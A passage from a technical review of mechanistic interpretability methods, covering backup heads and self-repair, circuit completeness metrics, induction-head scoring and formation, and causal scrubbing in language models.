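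This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on ablation, so it avoids the problems with replacement values. But the prediction is fairly loose. A model that followed the three steps exactly would discard both names and have no basis for choosing between them, yet the real model still prefers the right one in about 77% of cases. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which their analysis does not cover. They also acknowledge that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

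### The backup heads

The circuit has several heads for each job, so Wang and colleagues removed all three known Name Movers at once to check that they had not missed any. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the model without these heads, other heads were now writing the right name.

They labelled eight of these as Backup Name Movers, using a cutoff they admit is arbitrary. In the intact model, four of the eight resemble weaker Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two each attend mainly to one occurrence of "John". The Negative Name Movers also changed. Their negative effect shrank, and head 10.7 began to favour the right name.

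*Conditional Co-Ablation* has since measured this handover on a new set of prompts. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this increase preserved the behaviour, the researchers removed the Name Movers again and held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by another 0.57.

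The paper's method ablates each head twice, with the Name Movers present and with them absent, and subtracts the first effect from the second to find heads that matter more without the Name Movers. Holding the eight heads with the largest increases at their normal outputs caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for Wang and colleagues' eight. The original list therefore probably misses some of the heads that compensate for the missing Name Movers.

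These heads also made the circuit more complete. The researchers removed one subset $K$, the three Name Movers, from both the model and the circuit and compared how much each lost. The losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backup heads and by 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' circuit. Adding the method's eight heads to the circuit without backups reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50.

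### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call it *self-repair* when other components compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted token. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the model respond.

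McGrath and colleagues usually found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation also disrupts later layers that use the layer's output. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

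Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. The experiment ablated whole layers on one type of prompt, so it could not show whether the same happens for individual heads or on ordinary text.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads in several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, mostly on text from a large training corpus. They define

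$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it costs only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in all the models. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

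Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. The first is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and whatever remains has a larger effect on the logits. On average across many layers, this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough guide. This compensation can occur even when no attention or MLP layer follows the head.

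The second cause is a small number of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons that do this vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair.

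Neither cause requires a mechanism for repairing damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar cancellation in unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, and it undid more when the previous layer wrote more strongly. They did not find this in GPT-2, so it probably doesn't explain the backup heads there.

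Layer normalisation doesn't explain those heads either. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalisation fixed, the documented backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. Other heads lost most of theirs, which made the backups easier to identify.

### What self-repair does to tests that remove parts

Self-repair affects the main kinds of circuit test differently:

- If a researcher removes one head at a time, a head that does much of the work can look unimportant because others replace it. The backup heads can look unimportant too, since they do little until something fails.
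- If the researcher removes the whole circuit but has left out its backups, the behaviour may survive, which makes the circuit look unnecessary.
- If the researcher removes the complement, the main heads still work and the missing backups make little difference. This is how the naive circuit can be so faithful.

Rushing and Nanda think the damage to circuit searches is often limited. A search only needs to decide whether a component matters, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an effect will often stand out even when self-repair halves it. The risk is greater for components near the cutoff and for narrow tasks in which self-repair is almost complete, such as the indirect object task. They suggest holding the normalisation fixed and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most.

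Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the problem as an *interaction* between a component and the rest of the model. Let $Y(x, \tilde x)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt $x$ but one component takes its value from the corrupted prompt $\tilde x$, and define the other combinations in the same way. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(x,x) - Y(x,\tilde x)}_{\text{effect of breaking}} = \underbrace{Y(\tilde x,x) - Y(\tilde x,\tilde x)}_{\text{effect of restoring}} + I$$

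where $I$ is the interaction. In the toy OR model, breaking $C_1$ in a clean run has no effect, because $C_2$ still works. Restoring $C_1$ in a corrupted run adds 4. The interaction is therefore −4, and it completely hides the importance of $C_1$ from a researcher who only breaks things.

The interaction can change which heads seem to matter. When the corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small swapped the two names, breaking and restoring gave almost the same ranking of heads, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.51 when the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it fell as low as 0.15.

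Interactions also affect tests of whole circuits. Ablating only the 26 circuit heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, more than the 3.68 from ablating all 144 heads at every position. Once the circuit is gone, the other 118 heads must push the model towards the wrong name, by about 1 in total.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a general method that classifies the connections into each component as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately.

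| Gate | Break one input in a clean run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Partial effect | Partial effect |

Most search methods only break connections, so they find all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but not to OR gates. A search that tests connections one after another will drop the first OR input it tests, because the other still works. It then keeps the second, because nothing else can replace it. Testing the inputs in a different order gives a different circuit, although both may be equally faithful.

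Chen and colleagues therefore ran each search in both directions. They classified connections that matter only when broken as AND, those that matter only when restored as OR, and those that matter in both cases as ADDER. To check these labels in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two inputs of the same gate. For AND gates, removing two inputs did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

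In the indirect object circuit, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads that Wang and colleagues had put in the same class, while AND gates usually joined heads from different classes. One would expect this if OR gates connect backups and AND gates connect successive steps of the algorithm.

On three tasks, removing a circuit found by the two-way search damaged GPT-2 small more than removing an equally large circuit found by a one-way search. The circuits were about equally faithful, so a faithfulness score would not have shown the improvement. But the classification depends on the researcher's choice of cutoffs. If one direction of the search keeps many more connections than the other, the method will mislabel some ADDER inputs as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues measured this mismatch at different circuit sizes and found it acceptably small when both directions kept about the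 same number of connections, so they used equal numbers throughout.

### Two meanings of completeness

Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the entire circuit from the model and checking how badly the model then does. Many recent papers use the word in this way, partly because nobody can test all the subsets that Wang and colleagues' definition requires. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives a formula for it:

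$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\text{complement}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

Here $m(\text{complement})$ is the metric when the researcher ablates only the circuit, and $m(\text{empty})$ is the metric when they ablate everything. A lower completeness score means a more complete circuit. The ideal completeness score is 0, while the ideal faithfulness score is 1.

The newer test also detects a missing backup. In the toy OR model, the complement of $C_1$ still does the task perfectly, so $C_1$ gets the worst score, 1. But a circuit can pass the newer test and fail Wang and colleagues' older one. If a task needs two heads together, removing either one destroys the behaviour, so a "circuit" of just one head scores a perfect 0 on the newer test. It fails the older test because it can't do the task alone.

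Parts that the model needs for almost any task can also score well on the newer test. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out GPT-2 small's first MLP layer alone made the model prefer the wrong name. That layer would look like a very complete circuit for the task, although the result doesn't suggest that it specialises in names.

### Scoring removal and damage to other tasks

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, published in October 2026, address both self-repair and this lack of specificity. They score removal separately from faithfulness and call the score *kill*:

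$$\text{Kill} = \frac{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{complement})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

With the same ablation, this equals 1 minus the newer completeness score. A second score, *net*, subtracts the average damage that removing the same circuit does to $n$ other tasks:

$$\text{Net} = \min(1, \text{Kill}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max(0, \text{Kill}_j)$$

For example, suppose removing a circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 on the indirect object task and scores of 0.4, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks. The −0.2 counts as 0, so improvement on one task can't cancel damage to another. The average damage is therefore $(0.4 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.125$, and the net score is $0.9 - 0.125 = 0.775$.

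Vaidyanathan and colleagues control for self-repair by removing a group of heads while holding later components at their normal values, so that these cannot compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary removal makes the backup heads (effect 0.74) look more important than the Name Movers (0.14). When they average over different choices of which later components to hold fixed, the order reverses, with 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups.

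The search method JuntaLearner tests sets of heads instead of single heads. It starts with large sets, learns which heads tend to belong to the sets whose removal does the most damage, and gradually makes the sets smaller. A head and its backup can be in the same set, so removing that set can reveal an effect that removing either head alone would hide.

JuntaLearner was tested on five tasks in each of three models, with scores that give more weight to small circuits. The table shows average scores over the 15 combinations for JuntaLearner with one setting per model, for patching heads one at a time, and for MAttr, a recent method that searches for circuits by ablating everything outside them.

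| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| One head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

On average, searching over sets was barely better than patching single heads, although it was four to seven times as fast on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the settings separately for each task raised the net score to 0.54. Holding later components fixed corrected the ranking of the Name Movers but lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. So far, the method's treatment of self-repair has been more useful for explaining the indirect object circuit than for improving circuit searches in general.

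JuntaLearner and MAttr had almost the same average faithfulness, but JuntaLearner had the higher kill score in 12 of the 15 combinations and the higher net score in 13. The heads that can do a task alone are often not the ones whose removal stops the model from doing it.

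## Induction heads and the loss on repeated random tokens

The indirect object circuit includes four induction heads, but most research on induction heads is about a simpler behaviour, continuing repeated sequences. Researchers usually test this behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that is then repeated.

### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose the text so far is "lamp river seven blue lamp". The pattern suggests that "river" comes next, and two heads in different layers can work this out together:

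1. At "river", a *previous-token head* attends to the token just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at "river" now also carries the information "preceded by lamp".
2. At the second "lamp", an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the current token. The query matches the key at "river", which contains "preceded by lamp", so the head attends to "river".
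3. The induction head copies "river" into the stream at the second "lamp", in a form that raises the logit of "river".

A single head can't do this. It decides where to attend by comparing the stream at the current position with the stream at each earlier one, and at first nothing at "river" shows which token came before it. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never form induction heads. To check the explanation, they changed the architecture so that each key also contains part of the key before it:

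$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. With these keys, a head can find "river" without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text. Ordinary one-layer models never showed this improvement. Deeper models with the change improved earlier in training.

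A different circuit can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a mechanism in which an earlier head attends from the second "lamp" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the position after that one. Li and colleagues call this Q-composition because the earlier head changes the later head's query. They call the three-step version K-composition because there the earlier head changes the later head's key. A test that measures only the behaviour can't distinguish the two.

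Trained heads also do more than the three steps describe. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating that head. Restricting the induction head to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%.

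### Scoring a head

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, not by their weights. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (*prefix matching*), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (*copying*). Heads do both to varying degrees, so researchers score each head on both.

For prefix matching, take $n$ random tokens and repeat them once, so that position $n+i$ holds the same token as position $i$. If $A_{jk}$ is the attention weight from position $j$ to position $k$, the score is

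$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{n+i,\;i+1}$$

A head's induction score is the average attention it places, from each token in the second copy, on the token that followed the same token in the first copy. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) use this score with 16 sequences of 128 tokens. They count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3, and as a previous-token head if its average attention to the preceding token exceeds 0.5. Both thresholds are far above chance, which is about 0.008.

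In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) instead count the highest-scoring 2% of heads in each model as induction heads. By that rule, every model has induction heads, even an untrained one. Scores from different papers also may not be comparable. Some researchers divide the score by the head's total attention. If that total includes attention from the first copy, where tokens have no earlier match, even a perfect head scores only about 0.5.

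Li and colleagues calculate the copying score from the head's weights. They multiply the matrices that embed a token, compute the head's value and output, and convert the result into logits. The product shows how attending to any token changes the logit of every token. If its eigenvalues are $\lambda_k$, then

$$\text{copying} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and positive eigenvalues correspond to copying. For example, eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 give a score of $4/6 \approx 0.67$. Olsson and colleagues instead ran the model on random tokens and measured what share of each head's increase in logits went to the attended token. In small attention-only models, their measure correlated well with the eigenvalue score.

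The prompt format can affect these scores. Olsson and colleagues put a start-of-sequence token before their prefix-matching prompts but mistakenly left it out of their copying prompts. They report that without this token, some heads that do prefix matching on real text get anomalously low scores. A likely reason is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when it has nothing to match. Li and colleagues found that head 5.1, which had the highest matching score in GPT-2 small, attends mostly to the start token during the first copy. Without a start token, that attention has to go to other tokens.

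### The loss at induction positions

These scores describe individual heads. To measure what the whole model does, researchers can use the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token that came next. Its unit is the nat. Suppose each token is drawn evenly from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and the model gives token $t$ the probability $q(t)$. The expected loss is then

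$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_t \ln q(t) = \ln V + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,q)$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution. KL divergence is never negative, so the expected loss on the first copy can't be lower than $\ln V$. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that is about 10.8 nats. Language models will usually do worse, because they favour tokens that are common in ordinary text. If a model gave half the vocabulary 19 times as much probability as the other half, its expected loss would be about 11.7.

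In the second copy, the model can attend to the first, so the loss can fall almost to zero. A probability of 0.9 on the right token gives a loss of 0.105 nats. The following losses are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Position | Token | Loss | Induction position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | 11.4 | No |
| 2 | river | 12.0 | No |
| 3 | seven | 10.9 | No |
| 4 | blue | 11.7 | No |
| 5 | lamp | 11.2 | No |
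| 6 | river | 0.9 | Yes |
| 7 | seven | 0.3 | Yes |
| 8 | blue | 0.1 | Yes |

The second "lamp" doesn't count, although it is a repeated token. The model has to predict it from "blue", which has appeared only once, so the model has no earlier successor to copy and no sign that the sequence is about to repeat. If the sequence appeared a third time, the third "lamp" would count, because "lamp" would already have followed "blue" once.

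The average loss is 0.43 nats at the three induction positions and 11.44 at the other five, a difference of 11.0. Including position 5 by mistake would raise the first average to 3.1. With copies of 50 tokens, the same mistake would raise it by only about 0.2.

The minimum loss on the first copy depends on how the tokens are drawn. Li and colleagues shuffled a list of 100 common words. If a model had the list in advance, it could exclude each word once it had appeared and average a loss of about 3.6 nats per word on the first copy, since $\ln(100!)/100 \approx 3.6$.

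Researchers test a circuit by ablating it and measuring how much the loss rises at the induction positions. If the loss rises from 0.43 to 9, the circuit is necessary for copying. If the loss stays near 0.43 when they ablate everything else, the circuit is sufficient for copying.

Loss on the first copy of the random tokens is a poor check for general damage to the model. A model so badly damaged that it gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 on the first copy, lower than the intact model's average of 11.5 in the example. Loss on ordinary text would reveal the damage.

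As with other circuits, the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. In a 127-million-parameter model, Fittschen and colleagues zeroed the output of the first MLP layer, and what they call the copy loss rose from 6.2 to 11.5. One induction head's prefix-matching score fell from 0.70 to 0.03. When they replaced the layer's output with its average, the copy loss was only 7.8 and the head scored 0.80. The heads depended mostly on a constant from this layer, which the previous-token heads use to attend by position alone. Zero ablation alone would have made the layer's token-specific information look much more important than it is.

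### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads also help on ordinary text, where models generally predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They call this improvement *in-context learning* and measure it with

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

where $L_{500}$ and $L_{50}$ are the average losses at the 500th and 50th tokens. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra text. Olsson and colleagues found that this gain rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same period.

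The loss on repeated random tokens measures one ability, but the in-context learning score combines everything a model can learn from earlier text, such as the topic, the language, the characters' names and the author's style. The score also doesn't track a model's overall quality. After the abrupt change, it showed a gain of about 0.4 nats both in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so subtracting the loss at token 50 removed it.

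An ablation can improve a model's in-context learning score, the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, even when it makes predictions worse at both positions. If the losses at tokens 50 and 500 rise from 3.0 and 2.6 to 3.5 and 3.0, the score goes from −0.4 to −0.5, which counts as more in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads in small attention-only models appeared to increase in-context learning. They suggest that copying from the context can help with more tokens when ordinary prediction gets worse.

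### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in models with one to six layers. For their main results, they ran the intact model and stored all its attention patterns, then set one head's output to zero and ran the model again with the stored patterns fixed.

This method can show what an induction head contributes, but it misses most of what a previous-token head contributes to the induction head. The previous-token head affects where the induction head attends, and the stored attention patterns preserve that effect even when the previous-token head is ablated. The main results therefore apply to induction heads, not to the whole two-head circuit.

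In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The evidence was less clear in small models with MLP layers, because ablating a head may also affect the in-context learning score through the head's interactions with those layers. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their six full-scale models, where ablations would have required much more compute.

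| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Much of the evidence for the large models is based on timing, but each model had only 14 or 15 saved versions to compare, so changes that seem simultaneous may not have been. Other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers could also have formed in the same period and caused some of the improvement.

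Li and colleagues later added some causal evidence from larger models, including Qwen-7B. Using repeated random tokens, they selected the 10% of heads whose attention best fitted a model of human memory. These heads overlap with induction heads but aren't the same set. In most of the models, ablating them worsened the in-context learning score on web text more than ablating random heads did. Li and colleagues caution that self-repair may have affected the results, and that the heads may matter for some reason other than their memory-like attention.

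### The same heads on other text

A high score on random tokens shows that a head can complete repeated patterns, but the head may do something else on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues give examples from their 13-billion-parameter model, including a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, this head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one. Its copying score was only 0.20, and it did not always directly raise the logit of the right word. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further.

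Another head scored 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying. Olsson and colleagues tested it on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type, even though the words were usually different. The head finds something similar earlier in the text and continues in the same way, and literal copying may be a special case of this.

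Matching scores don't show which heads matter for another task. Head 5.1 has the highest matching score in GPT-2 small, but it isn't one of the four induction heads in the indirect object identification circuit. Those four heads signal where the repeated name first appeared.

### Few-shot learning

In-context learning often refers specifically to *few-shot learning*, where a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads are responsible for this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs represent the task, such as giving a word's opposite.

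Function-vector heads were found by first shuffling the answers in a prompt's ten examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. One head's output was then replaced with its average from unshuffled prompts, to measure how much this helped the model give the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no head in both groups, and the overlap in the others was 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction and induction heads ranking similarly high on the function-vector score.

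Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the top induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when they spared the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, the damage in models with more than 1 billion parameters was about the same as from removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did much more damage, even when they spared the top induction heads. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

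The results were different for the in-context learning score, which is the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects were closer in larger models. Induction heads can therefore help predict later tokens in ordinary text while contributing little to few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of metric explains most of the disagreement with earlier work.

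Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models later learn the function-vector mechanism. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed in the other direction. Another possibility is that these heads do both jobs and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. But function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter for few-shot learning, which is hard to explain if few-shot learning depends on combining the two mechanisms.

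Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction directly. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, placing a snippet of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens before some of the texts. The share of texts with a snippet started at about half and fell steadily to zero during training. They trained comparison models with the same amount of computation on ordinary text only.

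The snippets reliably raised induction scores but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On a set of simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text did best. When Sabry and Belz ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, in-context learning suffered more than when they ablated random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained without snippets. They conclude that the snippets spread induction over more heads, so the models depended less on the strongest ones.

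### How induction heads form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how training produces an induction head in a simplified two-layer model. The model reads item-label pairs, then has to give the label for one of the items. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is.

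In Muşat and colleagues' experiments, only three of these 19 parameters became large, and they match the steps of the induction mechanism. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. When the model could learn only these three, the induction head formed slightly sooner. They also proved that the three emerge in a fixed order and that the time this takes grows with the square of the context length. These proofs assume that all weights start at zero and that the data has no preferred direction, so they may not carry over to full language models.

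Fittschen and colleagues used random tokens to compare models that had first trained on different data. Some began with sequences of matched opening and closing brackets. Others began with English text in which a part-of-speech tag, such as "noun", replaced each word, or with ordinary text in English, German or Turkish. The researchers then reset everything tied to the original vocabulary and trained the models on English. The random-token test could still compare them because it measures where heads attend and doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

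Models that started with English or part-of-speech tags formed induction heads in the first stage, but those that started with brackets did not. After 10 million words of the second stage, starting with English had lowered *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss) by up to 45% compared with a random start, while starting with tags had lowered it by 20% and brackets by 11%.

To test whether the induction circuit caused this advantage, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of an English-trained model into an otherwise random one. They then trained the new model on 30 million words and measured how much of the original advantage it had.

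| Parts copied | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and the six circuit heads | 79% |
| Whole model, apart from the vocabulary | 100% |

The six circuit heads are two previous-token heads and four induction heads. When the researchers instead gave these heads and the first layer new random weights in the English-trained model, only 6% of the advantage remained. They also built the circuit by hand, using measurements from the trained model but none of its weights, and this version produced 102% of the advantage. The circuit's function therefore seems to account for the early advantage without any stored knowledge of English.

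The advantage was temporary. The randomly started model formed its own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words, and by 300 million words the English start lowered perplexity by only about 1%. The best bracket-trained model was then slightly ahead, although it had started the second stage without induction heads.

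## Causal scrubbing: testing what each part is said to compute

The loss on repeated random tokens can show that a model needs certain heads for copying, but it doesn't test the explanation that one head records each token's predecessor and another looks up that record. *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a way to test such an explanation as a whole. It starts from the idea that an explanation implies that some of the model's activations are interchangeable. For example, if a head only signals whether a name has occurred twice, its output on one sentence with a repeated name should work just as well in another. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

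### Swapping everything the explanation allows

The researcher first writes the hypothesis in three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a second graph of the simple steps the model supposedly carries out, and a list of which node in the model matches which step. Chan and colleagues give the example of a network that receives three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. The third number and another node, C, play no part.

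Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), so the right answer is "true". One round of the test could go like this:

1. Choose a random input with the same answer at D, such as (2, 9, 1).
2. For node A, choose an input that agrees with (2, 9, 1) on whether the first number is greater than 3. In (2, 9, 1) it isn't, so (1, 8, 8) qualifies.
3. For node B, choose an input that agrees with (2, 9, 1) on whether the second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 5, 3).
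4. For node C, choose any input at all.
5. Compute A, B and C from these separate inputs, let D combine the results, and compare the output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The researcher also randomises whatever supposedly doesn't matter to a node, such as the second and third numbers going into A. By the end, no part of the network is processing the original input, but if the hypothesis is right, the output should still be "true". If A actually passes on the sum of the first two numbers, the swaps will change its output and the network will probably make mistakes.

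Causal scrubbing resample-ablates everything outside the circuit, much as earlier circuit tests do. It also replaces activations inside the circuit with values that should mean the same thing, which lets it test what those parts compute.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later concluded in a comment that a simpler method would not have been enough. To get a single score for a whole explanation, a researcher has to apply every swap at the same time, because small errors in different parts can add up. This can be slow, since each path through the hypothesis needs its own input and the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

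### Loss recovered

Chan and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on induction heads in a small model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. They used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as a previous-token head.

They tested the heads on ordinary web text instead of random tokens, but only at positions where induction tends to help. To find these, they compared two simple predictors for each token A in the vocabulary. The first uses only how often each token B follows A in general. If that probability is $p$, the second predictor gives B the probability

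$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta\,(m-n)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, $m$ is how often B has followed A earlier in the same text, $n$ is how often something else has, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta = 2$, a continuation with $p = 0.01$ that has already occurred twice rises to about 0.36. The researchers put A on a list if the second predictor had a lower average loss by at least a small margin, and tested the model wherever the current token was on the list.

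The researchers did not check whether induction gave the right answer at a particular position. The text often doesn't repeat itself, so a good explanation must also cover when the induction heads should have no effect. This makes the test harder than one on repeated random tokens.

The researchers paired each text with one randomly chosen other text, which supplied all the replacement activations. The intact model had a loss of 0.160 at the selected positions. When the two induction heads ran on the other text, the loss rose to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this gap that it wins back:

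$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here the baseline is 0.213 and the gap is 0.053, so a scrubbed loss of 0.180 gives a score of $0.033/0.053 \approx 62\%$.

Like normalised faithfulness, the score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. A scrubbed loss of 0.220 gives −13%, because the swaps raise the loss more than the baseline does. A loss of 0.155 gives 109%, because the swaps happen to remove something that was hurting the model's predictions. Chan and colleagues therefore warn in an appendix against reading the percentage as a true fraction.

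### Testing the textbook account of induction

On the usual account, an induction head needs only three kinds of information:

- Its values (what it copies) come directly from the token embeddings.
- Its queries (what it looks for) come directly from the embedding of the current token.
- Its keys (what it compares with the query) come only from the previous-token head.

The researchers tested each claim by sending the real text along the claimed route and the other text along every other route. This recovered 90% of the loss for the claim about values, 79% for the one about keys and 51% for the one about queries, but only 35% when they tested all three together. The textbook account therefore leaves out most of what these heads contribute on ordinary text, even in a model with only two layers.

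They then refined the account in several steps.

| What the induction heads are said to use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also everything that certain first-layer heads do | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
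| Those heads' behaviour mostly replaced by simple rules | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For example, the product for the textbook account is $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 \approx 0.36$. The errors in the three parts seem to compound, so an explanation with many parts would have to get each one nearly right to score well.

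The first refinement, which reached 62%, takes into account that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way. Training can adapt the induction heads to this change. The researchers passed the real text through these first-layer heads but took all the attention patterns from the other text, so only the heads' typical behaviour could help.

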